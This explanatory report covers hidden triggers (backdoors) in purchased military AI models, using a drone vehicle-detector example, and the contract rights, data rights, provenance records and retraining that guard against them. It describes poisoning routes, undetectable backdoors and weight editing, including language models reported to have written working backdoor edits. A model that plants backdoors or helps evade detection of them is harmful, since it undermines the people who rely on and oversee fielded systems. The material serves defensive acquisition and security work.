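# Provenance records, data rights and government retraining as defenses against hidden triggers in military AI models

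## How hidden triggers get into a purchased model

A machine-learning model's behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers on example data. Armed forces often buy models from contractors, who build them from data and earlier models that other parties supply. Someone in that supply chain can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the model learns to perform when its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The model works as ordered when the trigger is absent.

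In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a program on the problem ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, starts from the position of a buyer whose procurement staff must decide whether to trust a model that an outside party developed. It concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor from a finished model and be certain it is gone. A buyer therefore has reason to act earlier, through the contract, the records that come with the model, and control over data and training.

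### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field its standard example in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and trained a network to find the signs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant a backdoor, they copied some of the training pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabeled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. A network learns whatever regularities reduce its errors on the training data, so this one learned to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

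The resulting network labeled 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It classified 89.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without tampering. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Those percentages are the two measures that researchers use for almost every attack and defense. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs bearing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities:

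- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

Here f is the model, x an input, y its correct label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the attacker's target label. An attacker wants both numbers high. Averages can hide some damage, though. In the traffic-sign network, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% while accuracy on warning signs rose. Someone who could compare it with the honestly trained network could have noticed, but a buyer normally has only the model it bought.

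Some failures look like backdoors but involve no attacker. For example, a program manager at the Army Research Office said in FedScoop's *Army looks to block data 'poisoning' in facial recognition, AI* that if every photo of a man named Frank shows him in a hat, the model may label any man in a hat as Frank. Reese and colleagues found such natural triggers often enough to complicate the search for planted ones.

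### A vehicle detector for a reconnaissance drone

A program office might buy a vehicle detector for a reconnaissance drone. The contractor downloads a public model that someone else pretrained on general images, then fine-tunes it (continues its training) on one million aerial images. A commercial data supplier provides 700,000 of the images, with labels marking each vehicle, and the government provides the other 300,000.

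An adversary would most likely want the drone to leave vehicles out of its reports. The trigger might be a panel with a particular pattern, strapped to the roof of a truck. The attack success rate would then be the share of trucks carrying the panel that the detector misses. Researchers have built attacks of this type in the laboratory. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, cites earlier work in which a specific T-shirt made a detector overlook its wearer, and other work that used a basketball as the trigger. It also cites evidence that triggers drawn digitally onto training images carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs, so the adversary would do better to poison the training data with aerial photographs of the real panel.

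### Four entry points

**Training data and labels.** The supplier's 700,000 images give attackers the most opportunity to plant a trigger. The supplier, one of its employees or a labeling subcontractor could poison them, and so could a stranger if the supplier gathers pictures from the web. Reese and colleagues describe a method that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Large public datasets are sometimes spread across many web domains, some of which expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can serve altered files to developers who still trust the address. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes subtle changes to the images but leaves their correct labels in place. The attacker also doesn't need many samples. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an experiment on language models in which 250 documents were enough. The government's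 own 300,000 images are safer only to the extent that the government knows who has handled them.

An attacker can pose as a model provider, upload a backdoored pretrained model to a public repository and wait for developers to build on it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of the realistic routes into AI agents, along with posing as a seller of training data. Gu and colleagues had already tested whether a backdoor survives retraining by the developer. They retrained the last layers of their backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

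A more recent attack, BadBone, hides a trigger in a pretrained model that has almost no effect until someone adapts the model. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before adaptation in one test, the same as for a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards in standard image tests. When the researchers tried six published defenses, most of the poisoned models passed as clean, although one defense caught the larger models with high probability. BadBone depends on the victim using prompt learning, which takes less computing than the fine-tuning in the drone example, so its figures do not apply directly to that case.

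**The developer's training process.** Whoever runs the training has full control over it and can add images, change the settings, or write the weights by hand. In the drone case, that means the contractor's engineers and anyone who has broken into the contractor's network. The makers of the contractor's tools could also interfere, since *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes attacks that work through a compromised training library. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, ranks recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's AI program as the hardest and riskiest route, but also the most likely to succeed.

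An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that later inspection may miss. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a large class of networks a malicious trainer can do this while leaving the model statistically close to an honestly trained one, even for an inspector who has all the weights. The backdoor lets its owner construct very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The proof that nobody else can do so rests on standard cryptographic assumptions. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a developer can also hide a backdoor in the network's architecture, the fixed structure that determines how the weights are used.

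Someone can insert a hidden trigger after training by altering the model's weights. Until the model is installed on the drone, it is a file, and anyone who can write to that file can change it. That could be a system administrator, an integrator who packages the software, or an intruder at the company that hosts it. Reese and colleagues cite researchers at the security firm Wiz, who got unauthorized access to private models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, because of weak separation between its customers.

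Planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights takes less specialist skill than it used to. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave commercial language models the weights of a target model and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The language models got no training data and could not run the target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a 100% attack success rate on all three targets. It changed six numbers in a simple network that reads handwritten digits. In a small language model that sorts news articles, it changed 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. The targets were small, and the other four language models each failed on at least one of them. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a comparable edit that a Microsoft researcher made to a larger model at about the same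 time. He altered ten neurons in a model with eight billion parameters, after which the model ran an outside script whenever a certain error message appeared. He said that Anthropic's language model Claude had largely worked out the technique on its own.

Tampering can also happen after installation. Researchers at the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's weights in the memory of a running server, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Acquisition measures do little against this kind of tampering, which is a matter of securing the fielded system.

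*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists states, criminals, commercial competitors, insiders and actors with few resources as potential attackers. These entry points differ in the access they require. An attacker can poison a public dataset or model without any contact with the contractor, but cannot be sure that the contractor will use it. Tampering with the training run or the finished model file requires an insider or an intrusion, which suits an intelligence service better than a lone hacker, but it compromises the specific model the attacker is targeting.

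### Why acceptance tests miss a trigger

Before it pays, the program office runs an acceptance test. Say it draws 3,000 images at random from the kind the drone will see and compares the detector's answers with the truth. Suppose, too, that the trigger pattern sometimes occurs by accident, in one image per million. The chance that the test includes it even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000 ≈ 0.3%.

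The office would need about three million images for a 95% chance of encountering the pattern. An attacker can also choose a pattern that never occurs naturally. In an earlier experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner that was dark in every genuine image, so no number of genuine images would have exposed it.

Now suppose the detector passes all 3,000 tests without a mistake. A standard rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because a detector with a higher rate would produce a spotless run less than one time in twenty. This is a real finding about images like those in the test. It is also a thousand times too coarse to register a one-in-a-million pattern, and the frequency of the pattern in nature stops mattering once someone uses it on purpose. Let q be the share of images with the trigger, a the attack success rate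 and e the ordinary error rate. Then

overall failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × e.

If q is one in a million and a is 90%, the backdoor adds less than one failure per million images. But if an enemy column straps the panel to every truck, q becomes 1 and the same detector misses nine trucks in ten. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, makes the same point about space systems, where a trigger in imagery or telemetry can cause a failure "at the time and place the adversary chooses".

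Real detectors also make ordinary mistakes, which can hide a backdoor. A detector that overlooks 10% of vehicles will miss about 300 in a test of 3,000, give or take 16, so one more miss caused by a backdoor would not stand out. A test can also hide a backdoor if the office sets aside part of the supplier's own collection for it. Any poisoned image in that part may carry a false label that matches the backdoor's output, and the test will score the failure as a correct answer.

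### Real cases on the public record

No one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in a fielded military model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers who ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories identified no coordinated attack.

Actual incidents have been cruder. Attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code, which runs without any trigger. Researchers posted a tampered language model, PoisonGPT, under a name resembling a legitimate one to show that people could be fooled into downloading it. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, though few details are public. Hershkovitz presents four cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users talked into offensive behavior in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and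 of the image dataset LAION; the pro-Russian Pravda network, which publishes propaganda online that chatbots then repeat; and a study that corrupted the data behind a drug-dosing model. None of the four involved a trigger in a military system, and neither did a spring 2026 incident in which a false intelligence report, produced with a chatbot's help, nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Scripps News mentions no suspicion of tampering, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* treats the episode as a warning about mixing data sources.

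The lack of reported cases is weaker reassurance than it seems. A backdoor has no visible effect until its owner uses it, and a government that found one in its own weapons would have good reason not to disclose it. TrojAI's fastest detection methods are also much less effective on large models. On the other hand, most successful laboratory attacks come from experimenters who controlled both the trigger and the test, and real attackers have had easier options. The case for funding defenses rests on feasibility and motive. At least the motive is documented, since the Lieber Institute's article discusses hidden backdoors as something the United States might plant in an adversary's models.

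### What a buyer can do through acquisition

The contract can secure delivery of the data and weights, and license rights that determine what the government may lawfully do with them. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets, software and training steps used to build the system. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials*, a senior Army acquisition official names "Trojan triggers or poisoned data sets" among the risks it should reduce. A chain of custody for the training data records who held each dataset and who changed it. The buyer can check that the delivered weights match the records by using cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes) and signed attestations of how the developer produced the file. Fine-tuning on clean data, which the buyer has grounds to believe no attacker has touched, is meant to overwrite a backdoor while keeping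 the delivered model. Retraining from scratch replaces that model with one trained from random weights. The last step is to test for surviving triggers, using scanners such as the one described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

Each measure protects against only some of the ways a hidden trigger can enter a model. Checking a hash cannot reveal whether someone poisoned the images before training began. If a government laboratory retrains the drone's detector from scratch on the same 700,000 supplier images, it may reintroduce the backdoor.

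## Contract rights to data, weights and retraining

A program office needs the file of weights to search a purchased detector for a hidden trigger. It needs the training images to look for poisoned ones, and both the images and the contractor's training code to build a replacement. Because the contractor and its suppliers normally keep ownership of this material, the office also needs permission to copy, change and share it. Securing the material and permissions in the contract does not remove a backdoor, but without them the office can do little more than repeat the acceptance tests, which a detector with a hidden trigger passes.

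The office has the most bargaining power before it awards the contract. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, quotes a 2006 report in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the Army and the Air Force lacked rights to technical data for several systems already in service, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport. The Air Force wanted government depots that could do essential maintenance on the C-17, but some subcontractors declined to provide the data. GAO concluded that the Department of Defense has its greatest leverage early in an acquisition. The Department's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) links this to competition, which is more likely at the start. A bidder that refuses to license its weights can lose to one that agrees, but after the award the office can get them only from the contractor it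 chose.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) assessed how effectively the Air Force had included those rights in its contract requirements for selected weapon systems.

Vendors can also leave a program. Under Project Maven, Google developed software to recognize vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and the company later declined to seek follow-on contracts. A program office in this position can pass the model to a new vendor only if it holds the weights, the training material and the right to share them.

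### The standard licenses

Most defense contracts follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which provides standard licenses for technical data and software. Officials call these licenses "data rights", a term that does not cover patents or trademarks. The creator still owns the material even when the government holds the broadest license, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook.

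| License | What the government may do | When it normally applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Use, change and disclose the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do so | The government paid for all of the development |
| Government purpose rights | Use and change it freely inside the government, and share it with other contractors for government work but not for commercial work; usually becomes unlimited after five years | The government and the contractor shared the cost |
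| Limited rights (technical data) | Use and change it inside the government, and disclose it outside only in narrow cases such as emergency repair | The contractor paid for all of the development |
| Restricted rights (software) | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backup copies and modify it, with narrow exceptions for outside contractors | The contractor paid for all of the development |
| Specially negotiated license | Whatever the two sides agree, with limited or restricted rights as the minimum | The standard licenses suit neither side |
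| Commercial license | What the vendor's customary license allows | The vendor sells the product to the public |

In the DFARS's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), unlimited rights extend to use "in any manner, and for any purpose whatsoever", which would let any laboratory or rival contractor retrain a model. Restricted rights are the easiest to misread. They allow the government to modify software, which sounds like permission to retrain, but they limit use to one computer at a time, and a large training run uses many. Outside contractors may work on the software only for a short list of purposes, such as correcting deficiencies or responding to an urgent tactical situation. An office could argue that a backdoor is a deficiency, but it would be better off with a license that explicitly permits retraining.

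The funding test applies to the smallest part of a system that the parties can practicably separate, so one product may carry several licenses. If the government paid for the drone's image-labeling tool and the contractor had already paid for the tracking software, the government would get unlimited rights in the labeling tool and restricted rights in the tracking software.

The government gets unlimited rights to some technical data no matter who paid for it. The Department of Defense's short brochure *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* gives two examples: data on an item's form, fit and function, and data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training. "Training" here means teaching people to use the equipment, though someone buying AI could take it to mean training a model. The rule also excludes detailed manufacturing and process data, and a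 contractor would probably say that this exclusion covers its recipe for training a model. Contractors already complain that the Department stretches the category of "necessary" data. Law360's *How Govt AI Protections May Affect Contractors Data Rights* describes the Department's historical view of what is "necessary" as extremely broad.

### License and delivery

A license defines what the government may do with a file, but it does not require the contractor to deliver the file. The Department of Defense warns in its brochure that the DFARS license clauses contain no delivery requirement, so the office has to write one into each contract. Otherwise, an office could hold unlimited rights in the detector's training code and never receive a copy. An office could also make the opposite mistake and accept files without a license to use them. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense treats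 data and software as worthless to the government until it has both the license and an accepted delivery.

The brochure adds that "mere access" may not protect the government's interests. For the drone, access might mean that government engineers can view the training images on the contractor's system. They could spot some mislabeled trucks, but the contractor could withdraw access or change the images, and the engineers would have no copy to retrain from.

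Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* advises program managers to negotiate for periodic delivery of source code, build procedures, databases, test results, data sets and whatever else they need to test, debug, deploy and operate the software. The list does not mention model weights or training settings, so an office buying a detector should name them in the contract. Periodic delivery suits models because a contractor that retrains the detector every few months produces a new file each time, and each one is another opportunity for tampering.

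Benjamin McMartin, a procurement lawyer at George Mason University, told Federal News Network that under the DFARS licenses, contractors do not traditionally develop and deliver information about how they built a model. A vendor may therefore have no price for this information, and perhaps does not routinely keep it.

An office may not know at award whether it will ever retrain the detector. For uncertain needs the brochure suggests a priced option, in which the contractor commits in advance to a price for later delivery or a broader license. Suppose the option price is $1 million, the contractor would ask for $4 million after award, and the office sees one chance in ten that it will need the images. A fee for the option is then worth paying up to

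0.1 × ($4 million − $1 million) = $300,000.

The figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that the contractor deletes the images. The option should oblige it to keep them.

The DFARS also has a long-standing deferred ordering clause, which lets the government order technical data or software during the contract and for up to three years after accepting the contract's other items. The government pays for conversion, copying and delivery. A separate deferred delivery clause, with a two-year limit, covers items the contract already names. Deferred ordering is a weak fallback for a model because it covers only material the contractor generated while performing the contract. The fine-tuned weights and any training code written for the job would probably qualify. The supplier's 700,000 images and the downloaded pretrained model would not qualify if they existed before the contract,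 although both are among the most likely places for a backdoor to start.

Escrow is a compromise when a vendor will not deliver its files immediately. A neutral company holds a copy and releases it when an agreed event occurs. Commercial agreements usually name bankruptcy or the end of product support, so an office worried about hidden triggers would need to add suspected tampering. It would also need the hash of the deposited weights on the day of delivery, to show later that the file in escrow is the one running on a drone. It would need a license to modify the released files as well, since escrow provides only the copy.

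### Weights and training data under old definitions

The DFARS definitions predate the purchase of trained models. Computer software covers programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the program. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information other than software. A computer database is a collection of data in a form a computer can process, and it does not count as software.

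Training code is clearly software, but weights are harder to classify. A contractor could call them a database, since they are a long list of numbers. A government lawyer could argue that they are part of the program, because the detector's code can't recognize anything without them. If the contractor paid for all the development, who may retrain the detector could depend on this classification. Restricted rights in software let a service contractor correct deficiencies, while limited rights in technical data, which includes databases, prevent most outside contractors from receiving the file.

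The funding test is also hard to apply. National Law Review observes that the framework "was not designed for AI" and lists open questions, including who owns fine-tuned weights and whether a model counts as developed exclusively with government funds. In the drone case, someone else paid to train the public model and the government paid for the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing numbers, so nobody can identify which part of the final file the government paid for. Shared funding would suggest government purpose rights, but the contractor could argue that the valuable part came from private work. The rights would be clearer if the contractor left the public model unchanged and stored the results of fine-tuning in a small add-on file, which the parties could license separately.

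An office can avoid these arguments by defining "model weights" in the contract, listing the file as a deliverable and negotiating a special license for it. That takes negotiating time and probably money, but much less than a dispute over definitions would take after someone suspects a backdoor.

Training data raises a different problem because a contractor cannot pass on rights it does not have. The supplier may have licensed its 700,000 images for training one company's models and forbidden further copying. National Law Review warns that contractors can discover that they "cannot legally deliver what the contract requires". The office should therefore ask bidders for their data licenses before award. If a supplier's terms are too narrow, the contractor can renegotiate them or use other images, or the government can buy its own license from the supplier. An agreement that lets government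 engineers inspect the images at the supplier's premises is cheaper, but it would let them only search for poisoned images, not retrain the model.

According to Law360, datasets do not count as software, which limits the protection that contractors get from commercial licensing, and the Department could press for greater rights if anyone modifies a commercial dataset during the contract. Correcting false labels is a modification, so a contractor may have a reason to leave them alone, even though a buyer worried about poisoning would want them fixed. Agreeing beforehand who gets which rights in the corrected labels would weaken that reason.

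Developers who publish a pretrained model often withhold its training data, so the drone contractor may be unable to deliver that data even under a contract that grants broad rights to it. If an attacker poisoned the data, nothing the contractor could deliver would reveal the poisoning, and the office must either test the pretrained model or avoid it.

### The 2025 supplement on AI

On August 25, 2025, the Department issued *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, a fifteen-page supplement to its guidebook. Trope counts nine references to retraining in it. The supplement lists possible program objectives, including tuning a model on new data, letting the government or outside partners modify the system, and sustaining it without depending on the contractor.

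A program that intends to retrain a model is supposed to explain in its intellectual property strategy how it will secure rights to "training data, model weights, and supporting documentation". The supplement classifies weights and other learned parameters as model data, which it links to the ability to maintain and retrain the model and modify its behavior. It also stresses the quality of training and evaluation data, and advises offices to identify which types of data a model depends on at different stages of its development and use, because that affects which rights they should obtain.

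This guidance is more useful to a program office than the DFARS definitions because it lists weights as something to negotiate for. It creates no license, however, so an office still has to negotiate the terms. The specialists described on the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Cadre* page can help, since they advise programs on special licenses and contract language.

Trope's main criticism is that the words "if the program will retrain models" don't specify whether the developer, the Department or another contractor would do the retraining. Each possibility calls for a different license. A developer might be willing to retrain the model itself but refuse to give a competitor access to the weights, or agree only at a high price and with restrictions on use. The supplement also doesn't specify who chooses the new data. Trope expects that if both sides postpone these questions,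 they will end up disputing them during the contract.

The criticism is fair, and hidden triggers strengthen it. If the developer also does the retraining, an engineer who planted the original backdoor could plant it again. An office that wants to guard against this needs the right to retrain the model in-house or to choose an independent laboratory to do it.

Trope also thinks the phrase about modifying behavior suggests that the Department cares less about repairing models than about putting them to new uses, perhaps ones the contract forbids. His example is a reconnaissance model retrained to select targets. The worry is reasonable, but the phrase is weak evidence for it, because removing a backdoor also modifies a model's behavior.

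The supplement advises offices to explain why they want each right and to tie those reasons to operational goals, risks and sustainment plans. For the drone, the license could let the government, or a laboratory that does not compete with the contractor, retrain the detector to find or remove hidden behavior. Trope points out that the Department often cannot discuss its plans because they are classified, and that a company may wait months, sometimes more than a year, for a clearance. A license limited to security work partly avoids this problem because the office can explain the threat of a backdoor without describing a mission.

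### Services and other transactions

The supplement briefly mentions that the Department may buy AI as a service. Usually, the vendor then runs the model on its own computers, and the government sends inputs and receives outputs. The office has no file to hash, scan or retrain. Trope notes that a buyer that wants to work on the model directly would need a contractual right to access it, either remotely or on the premises where it runs. The vendor could offer to retrain the model on government data, but its own staff would still control the retraining, on its own network.

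Frequent updates add to the problem because each one replaces weights that the office has checked. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the strategy makes deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary buying criterion, although permission to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. A vendor that met this target would keep replacing its model. The contract can reduce the problem by fixing the model version and requiring the vendor to give notice and make a new delivery before any change.

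The Department increasingly buys new technology through other transaction agreements, which are contracts that Congress allows it to use outside the ordinary procurement rules. The DFARS does not apply to them, so the government gets the standard licenses and the deferred-ordering clause only if the parties write them in. This makes it easier to draft terms that suit a model, with weights and training settings defined by name. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* explains that the Department's 2025 manual on contractor data covers both these agreements and ordinary procurement contracts. However, the manual is guidance for officials and does not give the government a license from a vendor.

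### Objections from vendors

AI companies often treat a model's weights as their most valuable property and give customers no access to them. Trope expects many of them to decline to bid if the Department demands the right to retrain models however it likes. He also asks whether the Department might reinterpret a license so that it can transfer a developer's model to that developer's competitors. National Law Review warns that companies selling one model to many customers can accidentally give the government broad rights and damage the rest of their business.

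Department of Defense instructions require fair treatment of intellectual property owners. The Department's guidebook tells officials to respect privately funded work and to negotiate special licenses where these better balance both sides' interests. It also cites Congress's concern that the Department should not pay more than once for the same work. That concern is a good reason to refuse a contractor that wants to sell back fine-tuning the government has already funded, but it has little bearing on a model the vendor built with its own money.

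For such a model, a narrow license is a better response than a statement of policy. Looking for a trigger doesn't require the right to sell the model or install it in other weapons. The license could confine the weights to a government facility, bar the vendor's competitors from the work and require deletion of the copies afterwards. The vendor would charge for the remaining risk of a leak. The office would also give up benefits of a broader license, such as the freedom to hire a new contractor to maintain the detector.

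A proposal from the Atlantic Council would have the government assemble imagery, sonar recordings and other mission data, let vendors train models on it, and offer the resulting models to military users through a central catalog. The government would then already hold the training data and could control who handles it, which would remove part of the dispute over data rights. It would still need rights to the weights, because a vendor could start from a backdoored pretrained model or tamper with training.

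The 2026 dispute between the Department and Anthropic shows how much control a vendor can retain. Anthropic had received a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its policy restricted how the Department could use its Claude models. According to Trope, the Department then insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to all but lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department designated the company a supply chain risk under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In March 2026 a federal district court temporarily blocked that designation and found no legitimate basis for inferring that Anthropic might become a saboteur. By mid-April the government had appealed, and a second designation under another law was still in litigation. The dispute was about permitted uses,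 and a license for all lawful uses would not in itself have given the Department the weights or the right to retrain them. A buyer without those rights can only accept the vendor's terms or replace the model.

### Rights for the drone contract

The office can now list the drone detector's deliverables. Under the guidebook, officials should match each one with a license, and the table also lists the check or retraining that depends on it.

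| Deliverable | Right the office needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final detector weights, and each later version | Copy, test and modify them; share them with a chosen laboratory | Comparing hashes, scanning for triggers, fine-tuning on clean data |
| The exact pretrained model that the contractor downloaded | Copy and modify it under its public license | Comparing it with the published file; testing it for a backdoor before fine-tuning |
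| The supplier's 700,000 images and labels | Copy, inspect, relabel and train on them, with the supplier's written consent | Searching for poisoned images; retraining from scratch on the images that pass |
| The government's 300,000 images as the contractor used them, with any new labels | Use and change the contractor's labels; the government should keep its rights in the images | Finding changes to the originals; preparing a clean set for fine-tuning |
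| Training code, settings and software versions | Run and modify them on as many computers as training needs; share them with a chosen laboratory | Repeating the contractor's training run; retraining without the contractor |
| Bill of materials, training logs and signed records | Use them and disclose them to evaluators and investigators | Tracing the origin of each part; checking the weights against the records |
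| List of images used in training and in the contractor's own tests | Disclose it to government testers | Keeping training images out of the acceptance test |

The final row supports an existing rule. Courtney cites a Department testing manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers can confirm that independence only if they know what data the contractor used.

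Some items in the table are useful only in combination. The office can fine-tune the detector with the weights and its own clean images, even if the supplier refuses to release anything. To retrain from scratch on the original collection, it needs the supplier's images, the labels and the training code, and any one owner can stop it by refusing. If the supplier refuses, the office could train on the government's 300,000 images alone, with some loss of accuracy.

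The office should check that the files work before it accepts them. The Department of Defense manual on contractor data includes procedures for inspection and acceptance. To inspect a model, an engineer from outside the contractor's team could load the weights, reproduce a few of the reported test results and run the training code on a small sample of the images. Courtney describes how one service's attempt to fine-tune another's model can otherwise break down before training begins, if the two label their data differently or store it in different formats.

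## What an AI bill of materials records and what it can reveal

The contract for the drone's detector requires an AI bill of materials so that the office can trace where each part of the model came from. Bills of materials began in manufacturing. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces them to weapon drawings from the First World War, on which engineers listed each component and its quantity. Software makers later needed similar lists because they too were assembling products from parts that other people had made.

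### From software lists to AI lists

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, their versions and licenses, and the other components each one depends on. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. Log4Shell, a security flaw disclosed in December 2021, was in a component that more than 10 million software projects contained as a hidden dependency, according to Zhang and colleagues. An organization with these lists could search them for the component instead of examining each program. Earlier that year, an executive order had required such lists for software sold to federal agencies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, then defined their minimum contents.

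For the drone's detector, a software list would include the training library and the image-processing packages. That would help if someone had compromised the library. But the list would show the weights as a single file, with no record of how they were trained. Two detectors can run on identical software and differ only in their training images, and one may have a backdoor.

An AI bill of materials records the model's lineage (the earlier models it descends from), its datasets, its training configuration, and hashes that tie each entry to a particular file. The training configuration includes settings such as the number of passes through the training images.

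Some of this information already appeared in "model cards" and "datasheets for datasets", short documents that describe a model or a dataset and its limits. Researchers proposed both in 2018, and Hugging Face later adopted model cards. But these documents are mostly prose, which makes it hard to search thousands of them for one compromised component.

### Formats and proposals

Two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, dominate. SPDX appeared in 2011 as a way to track software licenses. The OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help find vulnerable components. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in version 1.5 in June 2023, and SPDX did the same in version 3.0 in 2024.

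These formats define where to record information, but a buyer still has to decide what information to demand. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes a seven-part list for the military: a model card, a data card, a record of how the developer trained the model, a manifest of pretrained components, a manifest of software, the results of adversarial security tests, and the government's rights in each component. The list would accompany a model whenever one service passed it to another.

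A stricter proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), reached Congress in June 2026. It would have barred the Department of Defense from awarding, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted a bill of materials.

| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.5 | Courtney's proposal | Bynum's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | A link from each model to its ancestor | A list of ancestors | All pretrained parts, with origins and licenses | Supplier, origin and lineage of each model |
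| Training data | How someone collected and prepared it, its size and known bias | Its contents and the parties responsible for it | Source, coverage, labeling method, known gaps | Twelve fields per dataset, including supplier, creator, country of origin and processing history |
| Training configuration | Settings, plus free-text notes | Learning approach and architecture, with production steps in a separate section | Settings, computers used, saved intermediate versions | Settings of deployed models, and the software needed for training |
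| Hashes | Available for any file | Available for any component | Not mentioned | An "integrity reference" for each model and dataset |
| Test results | Performance figures and a risk rating | Performance figures | Performance figures and results of simulated attacks | Performance figures such as accuracy and latency |

Nearly all the AI fields in these formats are optional. A file can pass an automatic format check without recording where the training images came from, so an office that asks only for "a CycloneDX file" may get very little information.

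Courtney's proposal is the only one of the four that calls for the results of deliberate attacks on the model, the kind of test most likely to find a trigger. But it omits hashes, and without them two services could hold different weights and both believe that the same list described their copy.

Bynum's amendment has the most demanding data requirements, and a buyer worried about poisoning would want most of its twelve fields. It doesn't define "integrity reference", though elsewhere it gives cryptographic hashes as an example of an identifier. It also requires a change history that shows who modified components, when and why. Much of the rest, including cloud accounts, storage systems, network paths and the credentials the system uses, has little to do with hidden triggers. Because the amendment covers anything that uses AI, both a drone and an office suite with a writing assistant would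 need a list.

The amendment's best-known feature would give a contractor 48 hours to deliver an updated list after the Department requested one. The contractor would not have to report changes as they happened, so a vendor could replace the detector's weights in May and the office might not learn of it until October, when it next asked. The deadline is still short enough that a contractor that has to ask its image supplier, which then has to ask a labeling firm, will miss it unless it collected the answers beforehand.

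If the office hires a contractor to build the detector, the contractor can initially list the pretrained model and the images it plans to use, but not the hash of the final weights, which don't exist yet. The office would need a second list at delivery.

### A bill of materials for the drone detector

A shortened list for the detector might look like this. The entries are invented, and a real list would also include perhaps several hundred software packages.

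| Item | Entry | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered model | Vehicle detector 1.0, hash 7c1e… | The contractor computed the hash |
| Pretrained model | Public image model 2.1, downloaded from a public repository on March 4, hash 41ab… | The contractor's download log |
| Data behind the pretrained model | "General images from the web", no further detail | The publisher's description |
| Supplier's images | 700,000 aerial images, release 4, hash e09d… | The contractor computed the hash; the supplier described the origin |
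| Labels on the supplier's images | Two labeling firms, names withheld | The supplier's statement |
| Government's images | 300,000 aerial images, hash b352… | The government's transfer record |
| Preparation | Images resized, labels converted to one format | The contractor's script and log |
| Training configuration | 40 passes through the images, library version, random seed | The contractor's training log |

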